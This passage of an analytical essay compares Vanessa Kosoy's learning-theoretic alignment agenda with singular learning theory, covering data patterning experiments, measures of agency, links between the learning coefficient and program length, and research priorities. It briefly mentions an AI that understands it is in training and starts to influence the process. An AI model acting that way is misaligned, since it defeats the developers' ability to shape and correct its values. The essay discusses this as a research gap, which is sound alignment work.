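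They then made two new training sets with extra strings of one type or the other, and trained 100 networks on each set and another 100 on the original data:

| Extra training strings | Predicted effect | Measured effect on λ | Mean accuracy on withheld strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 0.310 |
| Almost nested | Higher λ for Nested, so more networks learn Equal-Count | Rose for Nested, hardly changed for Equal-Count | 0.004 |
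| Almost equal | Higher λ for Equal-Count, so more networks learn Nested | Fell for both, and much more for Nested | 0.497 |

With the almost nested strings, λ changed as predicted and all 100 networks learned Equal-Count. With the almost equal strings, more networks learned Nested, as intended, but λ did not change as predicted. Wang and Murfet had tried to make Equal-Count more complex but made Nested simpler instead. They suggest the change in the data was too large for the linear approximation. A developer who had relied on the equation in the second case would have got the intended result by luck.

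The results also do not show that the networks learned as a Bayesian learner would. Ignoring lower-order terms, a Bayesian learner with 10,000 data points would reach the same solution about 99% of the time even if λ differed by only 1/2. On the original data, networks with different random starts and different orderings of the same data learned different rules. The experiment is good evidence that λ affects the outcome of training, but it does not confirm the formula for the odds.

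A developer who wanted Nested could more easily train on some of the withheld strings, correctly labelled. Patterning would be more useful where nobody can produce such examples, for instance because the unwanted behaviour appears only in situations developers cannot simulate. But Wang and Murfet used the withheld strings to tell which rule each network had learned, and they needed networks of both kinds to measure the susceptibilities. A developer who cannot tell an aligned network from a misaligned one could not make this measurement.

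Wang and Murfet add that the measurements take a lot of computation, that they changed the data only once, at the start of training, and that nobody has yet connected these structural measurements with safety. Still, patterning is more than description, because it aims to produce networks with chosen properties and uses λ to do it.

### Recognising an agent

Kosoy's programme has the opposite mismatch, since *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* includes "Descriptive Agent Theory" among its key problems. AIXI specifies what an ideal agent would do with a given goal. Kosoy also wants to know which systems in the world are agents and what their goals are. She would use the answer to learn human values, by treating people as agents, and to study how agents arise by accident, through evolution or inside an AI system during training.

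An older measure by Shane Legg and Hutter scores a system by the average reward it would earn over the environments in the Solomonoff prior. The score depends heavily on the choice of programming language. It also assumes that the system pursues a particular reward, so a highly capable agent with a different goal would score low.

An alternative definition, which calls a system an agent if it does the best possible thing for some goal, would count every system as an agent. A rock, for example, perfectly achieves the goal of lying still. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann used this kind of reasoning to argue that nobody can work out a system's goal from its behaviour alone.

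Kosoy's answer is to charge for complicated goals. Her proposed measure of agency is roughly

(length of the shortest program that achieves the goal at least as well) − (length of the description of the goal and beliefs),

for whichever goal and beliefs make this difference largest. Lengths are in bits. Suppose that a device behaves as if it had a certain goal, that the goal and the matching beliefs take 200 bits to describe, and that no program shorter than 1,000 bits achieves the goal as well. The device then scores at least 800.

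A device that plays back a list of 1,000 random bits perfectly achieves the goal of producing exactly that list, but describing the goal also takes about 1,000 bits, so this interpretation gives a score of about zero. Kosoy conjectures that randomly generated behaviour will nearly always score low under every other interpretation too. The rock scores about zero because a very short program can also produce the rock's inaction.

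The measure has some of the properties it should have. AIXI's score is infinite. A computable system's score is at most about the length of its own description in bits, so Kosoy interprets the score as the number of those bits that contribute to agency. Changing the programming language changes the score by no more than a constant.

But the measure ignores running time, which can give odd results. A program that searches every possible game of chess is not much longer than a description of the rules, and it would play perfectly if it could run for long enough. A real chess engine gets little credit for planning well because this short program can in principle do better. Kosoy acknowledges that the measure inherits AIXI's problems, and she expects to replace its measure of length with one that comes from a frugal universal prior.

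Inferring the goal is even harder. Kosoy conjectured that if the same behaviour is ideal for two goals, the goals must be nearly equivalent in a technical sense. The conjecture is false as she stated it, though a different version might be true.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) takes a more practical approach, based on prediction. In its first example, a mouse starts in the middle of a grid with cheese to its left or right. If the mouse always moves towards the cheese, the assumption that it wants cheese predicts its moves very well, and the measure uses this predictive accuracy. The paper gives algorithms for computing the score, whereas Kosoy's measure depends on Kolmogorov complexity, which no algorithm can compute.

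*Theory of Ideal Agents, or of Existing Agents?* treats detecting agents as mainly a descriptive task and explains why it needs a different kind of theorem from design. A designer needs only one agent with the right properties and can ignore the rest, while someone who wants to recognise agents needs results that hold for every agent, including clumsy ones. Bacteria and cats, for example, are unlikely to satisfy the strong properties a designer would ask for.

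Kosoy nevertheless wants the descriptive theory in order to design an aligned AI, and the theory would be part of that AI. The proposed system would consider many hypotheses about the world. Under each one, it would identify the agents, find its user among them, infer what the user wants and then choose the actions that best achieve it. A mistake about which systems are agents, or about what they want, would make the AI pursue the wrong goal.

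### Three paths to impact

In her interview with Petillo, Kosoy described three ways a theory of agents might make AI safer, only one of which involves a new kind of algorithm.

One path goes through deep learning. If researchers develop a theory, or at least strong conjectures, about how deep learning works, they could combine it with the theory of agents to reason rigorously about systems that engineers already build. Singular learning theory is meant to provide the kind of knowledge this path needs.

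Another path is to use the theory of agents to develop completely new algorithms, outside deep learning, that people understand well from the start. This path best fits the picture of Kosoy as a designer.

A weaker option is to reason by analogy. Researchers would prove that an idealized algorithm is aligned and then build a practical system that resembles it. Kosoy's example is Q-learning, an algorithm that has a mathematical theory and estimates how much future reward each action will bring. Deep Q-learning uses a neural network to make the estimates, and its inventors designed it by analogy with the simpler algorithm. Such an analogy can suggest a good design, but the proof does not carry over to the practical system, which could fail where it differs from the ideal one.

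Kosoy's preference for generality also has a descriptive side. She told Petillo that she wants the theory to cover humans and possible aliens as well as AI, partly because nobody knew which algorithms would lead to the most dangerous systems. A theory of one new design would not need to cover humans, aliens or other kinds of AI.

### What would count as success

Both programmes describe systems and hope to build them, so the difference between them is clearer in what they would accept as a good result. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) set out one standard, from outside both programmes, in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. They argue that a physics-like theory of neural networks, which they call *learning mechanics*, is emerging. They want it to follow from first principles, make quantitative claims and have clearly stated limits, with experiments confirming every major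 development.

They observe that the successful work so far favours "accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds". They also expect the theory to fail for many small or specially constructed networks, and accept this in exchange for a simple account of realistic ones. Suppose a formula predicts the final loss of 997 out of 1,000 training runs to within 1% and is badly wrong about the other three. An engineer planning training runs would be very happy with it. Someone who wanted a safety guarantee would have to treat the three exceptions as counterexamples, especially if an attacker could seek them out.

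Most experimental work in singular learning theory aims to meet the standard that Simon and colleagues describe. Researchers check whether λ predicts compressibility, whether λ jumps when behaviour changes and whether patterning produces the intended algorithm. They also want tools that work on trained networks. That is a separate achievement, because a correct theorem may not lead to a usable tool, and a tool can work for the wrong reason, as it did with the almost equal strings.

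Kosoy would like an argument for AI alignment similar to the security proofs in cryptography. Nobody has proved that factoring large numbers is hard, but cryptographers can prove that anyone who broke certain encryption schemes could also factor large numbers. Such a proof replaces a vague question about every possible attack with a definite claim, that factoring is hard, which experts can spend years trying to refute. The scheme could still turn out to be unsafe if that claim is false. The assumptions of an alignment argument would also need checking, because a proof does not apply when its assumptions fail, as when someone using a provably secure protocol chooses their birthday as a password.

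These standards lead to different kinds of failure. Singular learning theory would fail as a science if λ stopped predicting anything in large models, or if a simpler quantity predicted the same things equally well. It would fail as engineering if patterning worked only on toy tasks, or if its side effects were worse than the behaviour it removed. Researchers already know how to run experiments to look for all of these failures.

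A single refuted conjecture would not mean that Kosoy's programme had failed, any more than one broken cipher would discredit cryptography. A proof that no prior can be both rich enough for the real world and feasible to learn would be more serious. The programme could also produce correct theorems with assumptions that no real system satisfies. That outcome is harder to detect, because each new theorem would look like progress. Kosoy judges a theory partly by its explanatory power, its connections with other fields and its practical use. In 2023 she wrote that most of the work still lay ahead but that she had met no obstacle that cast doubt on the whole effort. Her approach is a reasonable way to judge a young theory, but it does not specify how long the theory can go without practical results before that counts against it.

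Kosoy also argues that understanding only part of intelligent agency is unlikely to be enough. If an AI system lacks the aspects that nobody understands, it is probably too weak to protect people from dangerous AI. If it has any of them, it is probably misaligned, because alignment is a small target and designers will miss it if they fail to account for something. By this argument, controlling one circuit or one choice of algorithm would not be enough. The argument seems too strong as a general rule, since engineers often control systems that they only partly understand. But they usually do so by trial and error, and Kosoy replies that this is no use when the first serious error could kill everyone.

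Her main objection to relying on experiments is that trends can change abruptly. Researchers may measure a steady improvement and miss a phase transition just beyond the range of their data. She compared this with climate science, where physics explains why carbon dioxide warms the planet. Without the physics, people would have only a correlation and could keep arguing about its cause.

This objection is strong against bare trend lines but weaker against singular learning theory, which is largely a theory of phase transitions. To answer it fully, researchers would have to predict a transition in a large model before it happened, which the experiments with the mouse and the cheese did not do.

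### Three meanings of "incompatible"

There is little evidence that the two programmes make contradictory claims, which is one thing that calling their aims incompatible might mean. Watanabe's theorem about a Bayesian learner and a regret bound for an infra-Bayesian agent can both be true, because they are about different learners and make different assumptions. The programmes come closest to a factual dispute over whether better control of today's training methods could ever be enough for alignment. Kosoy doubts that existing algorithms will stay aligned far outside their training data. Wang and Murfet call patterning promising, but their main claim is that it works in simple experiments, which does not contradict her.

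The shared vocabulary can make a difference in subject look like a dispute. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn argued that rival groups of scientists often use the same words with different meanings. Newton's "mass" is conserved, for example, while Einstein's can be converted into energy, so a physicist who assumed the two were the same would misread Einstein's equations. "Regret" carries a similar risk, since Elliott and colleagues use it for a property of one setting of the weights and Kosoy uses it for a learner's total shortfall. But Kuhn was writing about theories that compete to explain the same phenomena, and he thought translation between them was never complete. Both definitions of regret are explicit formulas, so anyone who knows them can translate between them.

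Both research plans can be followed at once, since one group can measure networks while another proves theorems about agents, so the plans are not incompatible in that sense. Developers might eventually have to choose between a patterned transformer and a new kind of agent, but not if Kosoy's path through deep learning succeeds.

A more immediate conflict concerns publication. Kosoy warns that breakthroughs in the theory of deep learning could also make AI more capable, and she wants alignment researchers who work on it to be willing to keep some results private. Simon and colleagues count faster training and better performance for the same amount of computing among the benefits of a good theory, but Kosoy might consider such results dangerous. She says the same concern may apply to other parts of her own agenda, so it is not a clear difference between the programmes.

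Finally, the programmes might compete for people and money, but two groups with identical aims would too, so this competition would not show whether their aims differ. Kosoy told Petillo that the main bottleneck was a shortage of theorists, and *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes many problems that new researchers could work on in parallel. A mathematician who joins Timaeus is not available to CORAL. Kosoy does not describe singular learning theory as a rival. She praised its researchers for staying in much closer contact with experiments than she does, and said that she hoped to set up an experimental group of her own.

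## Results that could connect the two theories

The programmes would come much closer together if a result from one answered a question in the other. This could happen if a conjecture of Kosoy's is true, because a good enough description of transformers would then also be the design she is looking for. Murfet and Will Troiani have connected the learning coefficient λ with program length, the measure of simplicity behind AIXI. In 2023 Garrett Baker proposed using singular learning theory to prove the kind of guarantee that Kosoy wants.

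### Transformers and the frugal universal prior

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy considers it plausible that transformers are "already learning algorithms for the frugal universal prior". Kosoy counts a hypothesis as learned only when the agent acts optimally for it, so this conjecture is stronger than the common view that neural networks prefer simple functions. The conjecture implies that the worlds a transformer can learn about form a class that meets all of Kosoy's requirements, including feasible planning.

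If that is true, describing what transformers learn and designing a prior become the same task. Similarly, a chemist who wants a glue that holds at 200 °C, and suspects that one already on sale does, could analyse it to get a recipe. The chemist might then learn from the recipe where the glue will fail and how to improve it. A mathematical description of what transformers learn would give Kosoy her prior, and she could then try to prove regret bounds for it or build it into an agent that plans.

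To confirm the conjecture, researchers would have to find a language in which the hypotheses that transformers learn easily have short descriptions. They would then have to prove that an agent can plan and learn efficiently with hypotheses from that language. The success of language models is some evidence for the conjecture, because it shows that a feasible algorithm can learn a great deal about the real world. It is weaker evidence about planning, since a system can predict text well without finding the best policy. The conjecture is hard to refute because nobody has specified the language yet. If transformers failed to learn some simple pattern, a defender could reply that the pattern isn't simple in the right language.

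CORAL's compositional learning theory could help find it. Kosoy expects the theory to show how learners can use the fact that the world is made of parts to learn with exponentially less data and computation. In the factory with 12 machines, for example, adding a thirteenth makes the single large table 20 times as big, while a learner that treats the machines separately needs only 20 more rows.

An experiment could test whether deep learning already works like this. Researchers could train networks on simulated factories of different sizes and measure how much data each network needs. If the amount grew roughly in proportion to the number of machines, the networks would be exploiting the factory's division into machines, and the theory should explain how. If each new machine multiplied the amount, an algorithm built on the theory might do better than the networks and replace them.

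### λ as the length of a message

Singular learning theory offers a candidate for the prior in Kosoy's conjecture. It comes from a theorem that Urdshals and colleagues proved alongside their compression experiments. In the theorem, a sender wants to transmit n data points in as few bits as possible to a receiver, and both know the architecture of a network. The sender first transmits a setting of the network's parameters, then the data, encoded using that setting's predictions. A more precise setting lengthens the first part of the message but shortens the second, and the whole message is shortest when the setting's excess loss is about 1/n.

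The whole message is then longer than the best possible one, which a sender who knew the true distribution could use, by about

λ log n − (m − 1) log log n.

With λ = 50, m = 1 and n = 10,000, the extra length is about 664 bits. For a regular model with a million parameters, it would be about 6.6 million bits.

In this code, a hypothesis gets a short name if it takes up a large share of parameter space. A share of 1/1,024, for example, corresponds to a name of 10 bits. These shares act as a prior, so one way to make Kosoy's conjecture precise is to ask whether a transformer's parameter space defines a frugal universal prior. The theorem doesn't answer that question. It covers independent data from a distribution that the network can represent exactly, and it doesn't cover planning. It also leaves out the bits needed to describe the architecture, because the sender and receiver already know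 it.

### A learner inside the Solomonoff prior

In *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, Troiani and Murfet (2026) add the length of the model's description. They start from AIXI, as Kosoy does. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded both their work and CORAL.

Solomonoff's distribution M is defined using a universal computer that reads coin flips as its program. M gives each string of data the probability that the computer's output begins with it. Some programs use only the first flips as code and the rest as a source of randomness. One such program draws parameters from a Bayesian learner's prior and then generates data from them, so its output follows the learner's own distribution over data.

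The hard part is making one fixed program do this for any amount of data, since no computer can draw a parameter with infinitely many digits. Troiani and Murfet's program narrows the range of possible parameters as it generates bits. In their example, the next bit is a 1 with probability (4 + w₁ + w₂)/16, where the parameters w₁ and w₂ are between 0 and 1. The program generates the first bit using the parameters at the centre of the square of possible values, where this probability is 5/16. It then picks a quarter of the square at random and uses that quarter's centre to generate the second bit. Before the third bit, it narrows the region twice more, to 1/64 of the square.

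The program narrows fast enough that rounding changes the logarithm of the probability by at most 1/t² at step t. These errors add up to less than 1.65, however long the program runs, so its probability for any data is within a factor of about 5.2 of the Bayesian evidence. If the data also satisfy the conditions of Watanabe's theorem, then

−log M(data) ≤ nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + constant,

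where L is the average loss of the best parameters on the data. The constant includes the length of the model's description.

The formula includes both kinds of simplicity, but their terms differ greatly in size. If describing the model takes 10,000 bits and λ = 50, the λ term reaches 10,000 bits only when n is 2^200, or about 10^60. With any realistic amount of data, description length would therefore matter far more than λ when comparing architectures like this one. λ matters more within one architecture, where every solution shares the same constant. This fits Skalse's point that a low λ means simplicity only relative to an architecture.

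The formula is also only an upper limit. If the data are fair coin flips, a model that has to learn the coin's bias has λ = 1/2, so the formula's limit on the extra loss is ½ log n. But a short program that produces fair flips has nothing to learn, and its extra loss stays constant. λ measures the loss from having to find good parameters from data, which the Solomonoff distribution can avoid whenever the parameters have a short description.

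### The geometry of a six-rule program

Murfet and Troiani (2025), in *Programs as Singularities*, work in the other direction, starting with an ordinary program and studying the shape of the loss around it. Their main example is a program that decides whether a string of As and Bs contains an A.

The program is a *Turing machine*, a simple model of a computer that moves along a tape and follows a table of rules. Each rule specifies, for one combination of tape symbol and internal state, which symbol to write, which state to enter next, and whether to move left, right or stay. This machine has three symbols (A, B and blank) and two states (reject and accept), so it has six rules. The machine starts in the reject state at the first letter. If it reads a B it moves right, and if it reads an A it enters the accept state and stays there.

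λ describes how much room there is around a solution, but a table of rules has no nearby settings. Murfet and Troiani create them by letting a second machine, which carries out the rules, misread each entry with some small probability. A rule has five possible misreadings: two wrong symbols, one wrong state and two wrong moves. The six rules therefore have 30 error probabilities, which serve as the parameters, and the correct program is the point where all 30 are zero. Near that point, the excess loss behaves like the square of the probability of a wrong answer, averaged over the inputs.

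Murfet and Troiani ran the program for two steps on the inputs A, B, AB, BA, AA and BB. They counted the ways in which a single misreading could change the answer. Only six of the 30 kinds ever did:

| Symbol and state | Correct instruction | Misread as | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank, reject | Stay in reject | Enter accept | B |
| A, reject | Enter accept | Stay in reject | BA |
| A, accept | Stay in accept | Enter reject | A, AB, AA |
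| B, reject | Stay in reject | Enter accept | B, BA, BB (in two ways) |
| B, reject | Move right | Stay put | BA (in two ways) |
| B, reject | Move right | Move left | BA |

The other 24 kinds are harmless on their own. For example, it doesn't matter what the machine writes after it finds an A, because it never leaves the accept state. Three of the misreadings in the table affect only the input BA, so together they add one direction in which the loss curves upwards. The loss curves upwards in only four of the 30 directions.

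The geometry thus reflects what the rules do. This is why λ often agrees with program length. If a program never uses some of its rules, their entries can vary freely, which lowers λ, and removing those rules would shorten the program.

The four curved directions don't determine λ, because misreadings that are harmless alone can cause an error in combination. On input A, for example, the machine might write a B by mistake and then misread the rule for a B in the accept state, which would make it reject. Murfet and Troiani don't calculate λ for the full program, but they prove that λ is at most 6 if only the 24 harmless kinds of misreading can occur, compared with a general limit of 12 for 24 parameters.

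### When the shorter program has the higher λ

The limit of 6 is a case of a more general result. If d kinds of misreading can occur and a program still gives the right answers after any C of them, then

λ ≤ d / (2(C + 1)).

λ may not increase with program length when the added code corrects errors. Suppose 20 kinds of misreading can occur in a program, so λ is at most 10. A programmer adds a check that introduces six more kinds but lets the program survive any single misreading. The limit on λ then falls to 26/4 = 6.5, even though the program is longer. A check that adds too many kinds of misreading would raise the limit instead. For example, tripling the code and taking a majority vote would raise it to 60/4 = 15. These figures are only upper limits, and they hold only if some entries are never misread, because no later step can correct a wrong state in the final step.

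λ can also differ between two programs that have the same length and compute the same function, so it can favour one of them where program length cannot. Murfet and Troiani found no such difference in their example. They compared the program with another one for the same task, which a computer search had discovered, but only for one kind of misreading, and there the two behaved identically.

Program length is more robust than λ in one respect, since switching programming languages changes it by only a limited amount. No similar theorem exists for λ, and Murfet and Troiani say it is unclear what one could state. λ depends on how the universal machine carries out the rules, and a machine that looked up the answers in a built-in table would hide the program's structure completely.

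A more basic limitation for Kosoy's purposes is that these links connect λ to the Solomonoff prior, which she wants to replace because no feasible agent can use it. A world can have a short, error-tolerant description and still take far too long to plan in. Supporting her conjecture would require showing that low λ goes together with easy planning, and neither paper attempts this.

### Baker's proposal

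In *My hopes for alignment*, Baker accepts Kosoy's argument that a regret bound is also an alignment guarantee if the reward represents what people want. Baker would still aim to prove regret bounds, but for real neural networks and human brains.

Baker called infra-Bayesianism the most successful mathematical theory of intelligence and alignment, but found its stack of assumptions "too high, too speculative, and too normative". Nobody had built the agents it describes, so few experiments had tested it. Aryal and colleagues have since built a small one, but it handles only problems with two actions, so most of this objection still stands.

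The objection that the theory is too normative concerns human values. Kosoy assumes that an agent's values take the form of a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number, and counts maximizing that function as success. If the assumption is wrong, an AI could meet this standard and still neglect what people care about. Baker would prefer to study how brains develop and learn what form values take in them. Many utility functions fit the same behaviour, and Baker expects knowledge of the brain to help identify the right one better than a general preference for simple functions would.

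Kosoy had already answered part of this in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. She observes that people recognise their irrational choices as irrational and often then change them. She therefore attributes such choices to limited information, limited computing power or noise, and still describes people's values with a utility function. This explanation is convincing for simple mistakes, but less so for choices like those in Allais's example if people stand by them after seeing the contradiction.

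Baker had once dismissed singular learning theory for similar reasons, after getting poor results from it. Panickssery and Vaintrob's weekend experiment on modular addition restored Baker's confidence. That evidence now looks weaker, because Vaintrob has since argued that mean-field theory explains modular addition better than λ does. The later experiments on compressibility are a better reason to think estimates of λ measure something real in large networks.

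The theorem Baker wants concerns two learners, Alice and Bob. Each has an architecture, a source of reward and an environment, and acquires values through training. The theorem would state when Bob ends up trying to achieve roughly what Alice tries to achieve. If Alice is a very ethical person and Bob is an AI, developers could then work backwards to the training Bob needs. *Whole brain emulation*, the attempt to run a detailed copy of a brain on a computer, would supply the facts about Alice.

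The mouse-and-cheese example is a very small version of this. Alice is a mouse that looks for cheese anywhere, and Bob is a network that first learns to go to the corner. With the same values of λ as before, a Bayesian Bob switches to Alice's policy after about 9,100 episodes if the cheese is away from the corner in 10% of them, and after about 54,500 if it is away in 2%. In this example, however, researchers already know both policies and can measure λ for each, which nobody can do for human values.

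Baker admitted several gaps in the plan. The one that has narrowed the most is reinforcement learning, which singular learning theory barely covered in 2023. Baker expected progress because the kinds of network that succeed in the settings the theory already covered also succeed in reinforcement learning, and because a small change in the weights changes the expected reward only slightly. Elliott and colleagues have since built a theory based on the regret of each choice of weights, though only for an idealized learner.

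There has been less progress on worlds outside the model. The version of Watanabe's theorem that Troiani and Murfet use covers such worlds if all the best parameter settings make the same predictions, but Watanabe's theory already allowed for them before 2023. The theorem would not cover a fair coin if the model allowed only probabilities of heads of at most 0.4 or at least 0.6, because 0.4 and 0.6 would fit the coin equally well but make different predictions.

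Baker also worried that an AI might come to describe the world in terms that human values don't use. Levine points to a partial answer by Wentworth and Lorell, who give conditions under which the concepts in one model must translate into those of another. Their result requires the two models to make the same predictions, but an AI that understood the world better than people do would often make different ones.

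The remaining gap is the case where an AI understands it is in training and starts to influence the process. Baker's plan was to give the system good values early and make sure they last. The theorems about λ don't help with this, because they take the source of the data as given.

### What a joint theorem would need

A theorem useful to both programmes might bound the regret of a network trained by gradient descent in every environment that satisfies one of a list of partial hypotheses. Regret would be measured by what people want, and the bound would depend on λ. Four parts of this statement still need new mathematics.

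For gradient descent, even the definition of λ needs revising. Training often slows down at a *saddle*, a point where the gradient is zero but the loss decreases in some directions. In the slope model y = a·b·x with a true slope of 1, the loss is proportional to (ab − 1)² and has a saddle at a = b = 0. Half of the nearby settings have a lower loss than the saddle, so the volume that defines λ doesn't shrink to zero there. Levine suggests counting only the settings whose loss is within ε of the saddle's, above or below, and asks whether the resulting exponent rises as training moves to better solutions. In this model it falls, from 1 at the saddle to 1/2 at the solution, so the suggestion would need to change.

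The theorem would also have to cover decisions over time by a learner that gathers its own data, a case that Elliott and colleagues leave out. Levine describes a theorem by Richens and Everitt that shows what a regret guarantee could add here. If an agent with a known reward keeps its regret low under many different changes to its environment, an observer can usually work out an approximate causal model of that environment from the agent's choices. For example, an agent that will pay up to $30 for insurance that pays $100 after a flood is acting as if the probability of a flood were 0.3. Their theorem doesn't show whether or where a network stores such a model, but researchers who measure internal structure might be able to find out.

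In nonrealizable worlds, the obstacle is that λ is defined by comparing each parameter setting with one true distribution, while an infra-Bayesian hypothesis allows many. One could instead define the loss as a prediction's distance from the allowed set. If the hypothesis is that a probability lies between 0.4 and 0.6, this loss is zero inside that range and positive outside it. Such a function is not analytic, so Watanabe's theorem doesn't apply.

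Finally, the theorem would need a reward that people can trust. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy points out that agents may care about things they don't observe, such as how many people have malaria. Suppose an agent sees only clinic reports, which show no cases. There is a 90% chance that the disease is gone and a 10% chance that the clinics have closed and 1,000 people are ill. The expected number of cases is 100, but the true number is either 0 or 1,000. An agent could do well by that average and still fail the people who are ill if the clinics have closed.

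## Which problems each programme would solve first

A theorem useful to both programmes would need results about networks, agents, partial knowledge and human values, and no group is large enough to work on all of these at once. Kosoy would start with a general theory of agents and leave networks mostly to others. Murfet, Hoogland and their co-authors would start with how training data shape a network and study agents later. This difference comes partly from the mathematics, but more from beliefs about which AI systems will be dangerous and how soon.

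### Kosoy's five problems

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* sets out five key problems, all of which start from AIXI:

1. Computational limits. No computer can run AIXI, and the agents that computers can run have hypotheses too simple for the real world.
2. Guarantees in each environment. AIXI does well only on average over its prior.
3. Values about unobserved things. AIXI's goals can refer only to what it observes.
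4. The observer's privileged place. AIXI judges theories of the world by how simply they describe its own observations.
5. The recognition of agents. AIXI is an ideal, and a theory should also identify the imperfect agents that exist and their goals.

An agent that applies Occam's razor to its own observations, as AIXI does, treats its senses as if they had a special position in the universe. Physicists call a theory simple when it has simple equations for basic things such as particles or fields. Kosoy points out that equations for the colour at each point on a person's retina would be very complicated, even if the physics behind them were simple.

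The numbering does not set the order of work. Kosoy writes that one line of research can bear on several problems, and that researchers will have to merge the successful lines into a single theory. The only ranking she states outright is that foundations come before applications. Her main application is *Physicalist Superimitation*, a proposed AI that finds its user among the agents in the world and infers what the user wants.

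A rough order does follow from what each result would need:

1. Find a language for hypotheses in which an agent can feasibly plan and learn.
2. Prove regret bounds for agents that use this language, including in worlds with traps and worlds they cannot fully model.
3. Find a way to state goals about the world itself, in a description that gives no observer a special place.
4. Define which systems are agents and what they want, using the language from step 1 to measure complexity.
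5. Design an AI that learns its user's values. Steps 3 and 4 define its task, and steps 1 and 2 show that it can do the task.

Step 3 has to come before step 5 because AIXI's framework defines an agent's goals as a function of its own observations. If a person sees through her eyes and an AI reads text files, there is no common set of outcomes on which to compare their goals. A theory of alignment has to be able to express the claim that the AI wants what the person wants, and this framework cannot.

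Kosoy does not finish each step before starting the next. She and Appel proved regret bounds without the language from step 1, which is one reason their algorithms are slow. But CORAL's choice of projects roughly follows the list. In her appeal for a third researcher, Kosoy names three main areas of work. Compositional learning theory concerns computational limits. Work on multiple agents concerns guarantees when no agent can have an exact model of the others. The remaining area is *metacognitive agents*, which can run programs and learn from the results as well as act in the world. Running a program seldom does irreversible harm, so such an agent could learn about computations by trial and error and use what it learned to plan more carefully around traps in the world. All three areas fall under computational limits and guarantees. The group does not currently prioritise unobserved values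 or the recognition of agents, the problems closest to human values.

People often ask Kosoy why a particular subproblem, such as nonrealizability, matters for alignment. She replies that every basic question about agency matters, because a partial understanding is unlikely to produce an AI that is both strong enough and aligned. This argument supports solving every problem without indicating which should come first. It also implies that much of the benefit arrives only when the theory is nearly complete, though Kosoy expects some benefit earlier, since a partial theory would give researchers better concepts for informal reasoning.

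### From training data to agents

The order in singular learning theory is easiest to see in the position paper by Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, who include Hoogland and Murfet:

1. Find out how patterns in the training data become structure inside a network.
2. Find out how this structure determines what the network does under new conditions.
3. Use both results to choose data that produce the wanted behaviour.
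4. Extend all of this to agents, which change their own data by acting.

Some singular learning theory researchers call the interpretability work "learning to read" and the control of structure through data "learning to write", and they think real progress on both is possible in the short term. They describe reinforcement learning as a further challenge because a system trained this way collects its own data. It may also develop representations that are harder for people to interpret, or jump suddenly to superhuman performance.

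Researchers have not kept strictly to this order either. Within a year of the position paper, Wang and Murfet had tried "writing" on small transformers, well before anyone had a general account of how structure determines behaviour. Elliott and colleagues have started studying agents.

The list has no step for working out what people value. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues define alignment as making a system try to do what a human wants, and set aside the question of whose purposes should count. They imagine developers who have written a constitution and thousands of pages of specifications, and ask whether training would produce the behaviour described in them. Kosoy wants the theory to define what it means for a person to want something. The two programmes may have different goals, or they may be working on different parts of the same problem, since a developer with a perfect definition of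 human values would still have to get a network to pursue them.

Both groups use the history of engines to defend theoretical work. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues note that the Industrial Revolution began with practical tinkering, but as engineers ran steam engines at higher pressures and temperatures, fatal accidents led to government investigations in Britain and France, and safety came to depend on a deeper theory of heat. Kosoy observes that people who know concepts such as heat, work and temperature reason better about engines even when they calculate nothing. The history fits singular learning theory's order of work somewhat better, because the engines came before the theory. But Sadi Carnot's limit on efficiency applied to every possible heat engine, which is the kind of generality Kosoy wants.

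### What the mathematics settles

The learning coefficient λ is defined only for a particular model and data source. Nobody can calculate it for agents in general, so researchers who use it have to start with some kind of network. The basic theorems also assume independent data points, so prediction is the natural starting point and agents are a harder case.

A regret bound needs a class of environments and a learning algorithm, and neither has to involve a network. Kosoy told Petillo that theorists in her field, unlike physicists, do not have to wait for data, because algorithms are mathematical objects. She thinks mathematics and existing knowledge of physics and other sciences could plausibly be enough to answer all the questions. That seems optimistic for the frugal universal prior, which has to suit the real world. It would be hard to tell whether a proposed language suited the real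 world without trying it on real problems, and Kosoy agrees that experiments would speed up the work.

Theorems also show that even if some setting of a network's weights would fit the data exactly, finding it can be infeasible for any algorithm, including gradient descent. Networks nevertheless learn from text, sound and images, so these kinds of data probably share some property that makes them learnable. Kosoy suspects that this property is related to the world being made of parts that interact weakly or change at different speeds. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also trace the success of deep learning to structure in the world, which they think takes the form of algorithms. If either is right, the geometry of the loss will not be enough to explain deep learning, and researchers in singular learning theory will need to make something like Kosoy's compositional theory an early priority.

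Otherwise the two lists are largely independent. Kosoy does not need λ to prove a regret bound, and Urdshals and colleagues did not need credal sets to measure how far a network can be compressed. Two mathematicians who accepted all the same theorems could still disagree about which problems to solve first.

### Leaving deep learning theory to others

Kosoy considers deep learning theory relevant because it might lead to the frugal universal prior. She does not prioritise it because mainstream academics already study it a great deal, and because a substantial breakthrough might make AI more capable.

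The claim about academics dates from 2023 and now looks weaker. *Quick Paper Review*, a 2026 response to Simon and colleagues' case for a scientific theory of deep learning, reports pessimism about such a theory almost everywhere. It says that perhaps three or four research groups in the independent AI safety community still hope for one, and that even academics who used to work on theory have become pessimistic. A field can have many researchers but few who expect to succeed or who choose their questions with safety in mind. Agent theory is still the more neglected subject by number of people, though. CORAL has two researchers, while Resolution, which has several interests including singular learning theory, plans to have at least 40 staff.

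Research in singular learning theory could also advance capabilities. When Wang and Murfet doubled the weight of certain tokens, a language model developed its induction heads earlier in training. A developer with no interest in alignment could use the same method to make a model more capable sooner. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues answer the objections that experiment is enough and that understanding is out of reach, but they do not discuss this risk.

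Kosoy's reasons are in some tension, because if the field is so crowded that one more researcher would add little to its understanding, that researcher would probably add little to capabilities too. The reasons fit together best if progress depends on rare breakthroughs that would help capabilities more than safety. Kosoy still thinks that discreet alignment researchers who are especially well placed to study deep learning can reasonably do so.

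She also gave Petillo a more practical reason. She is trying to build a mathematical theory, and deep learning does not yet have a good one she could use. This is a choice about where to start, and someone who starts with neural networks could want the same final theory.

### A discussion of safer language models

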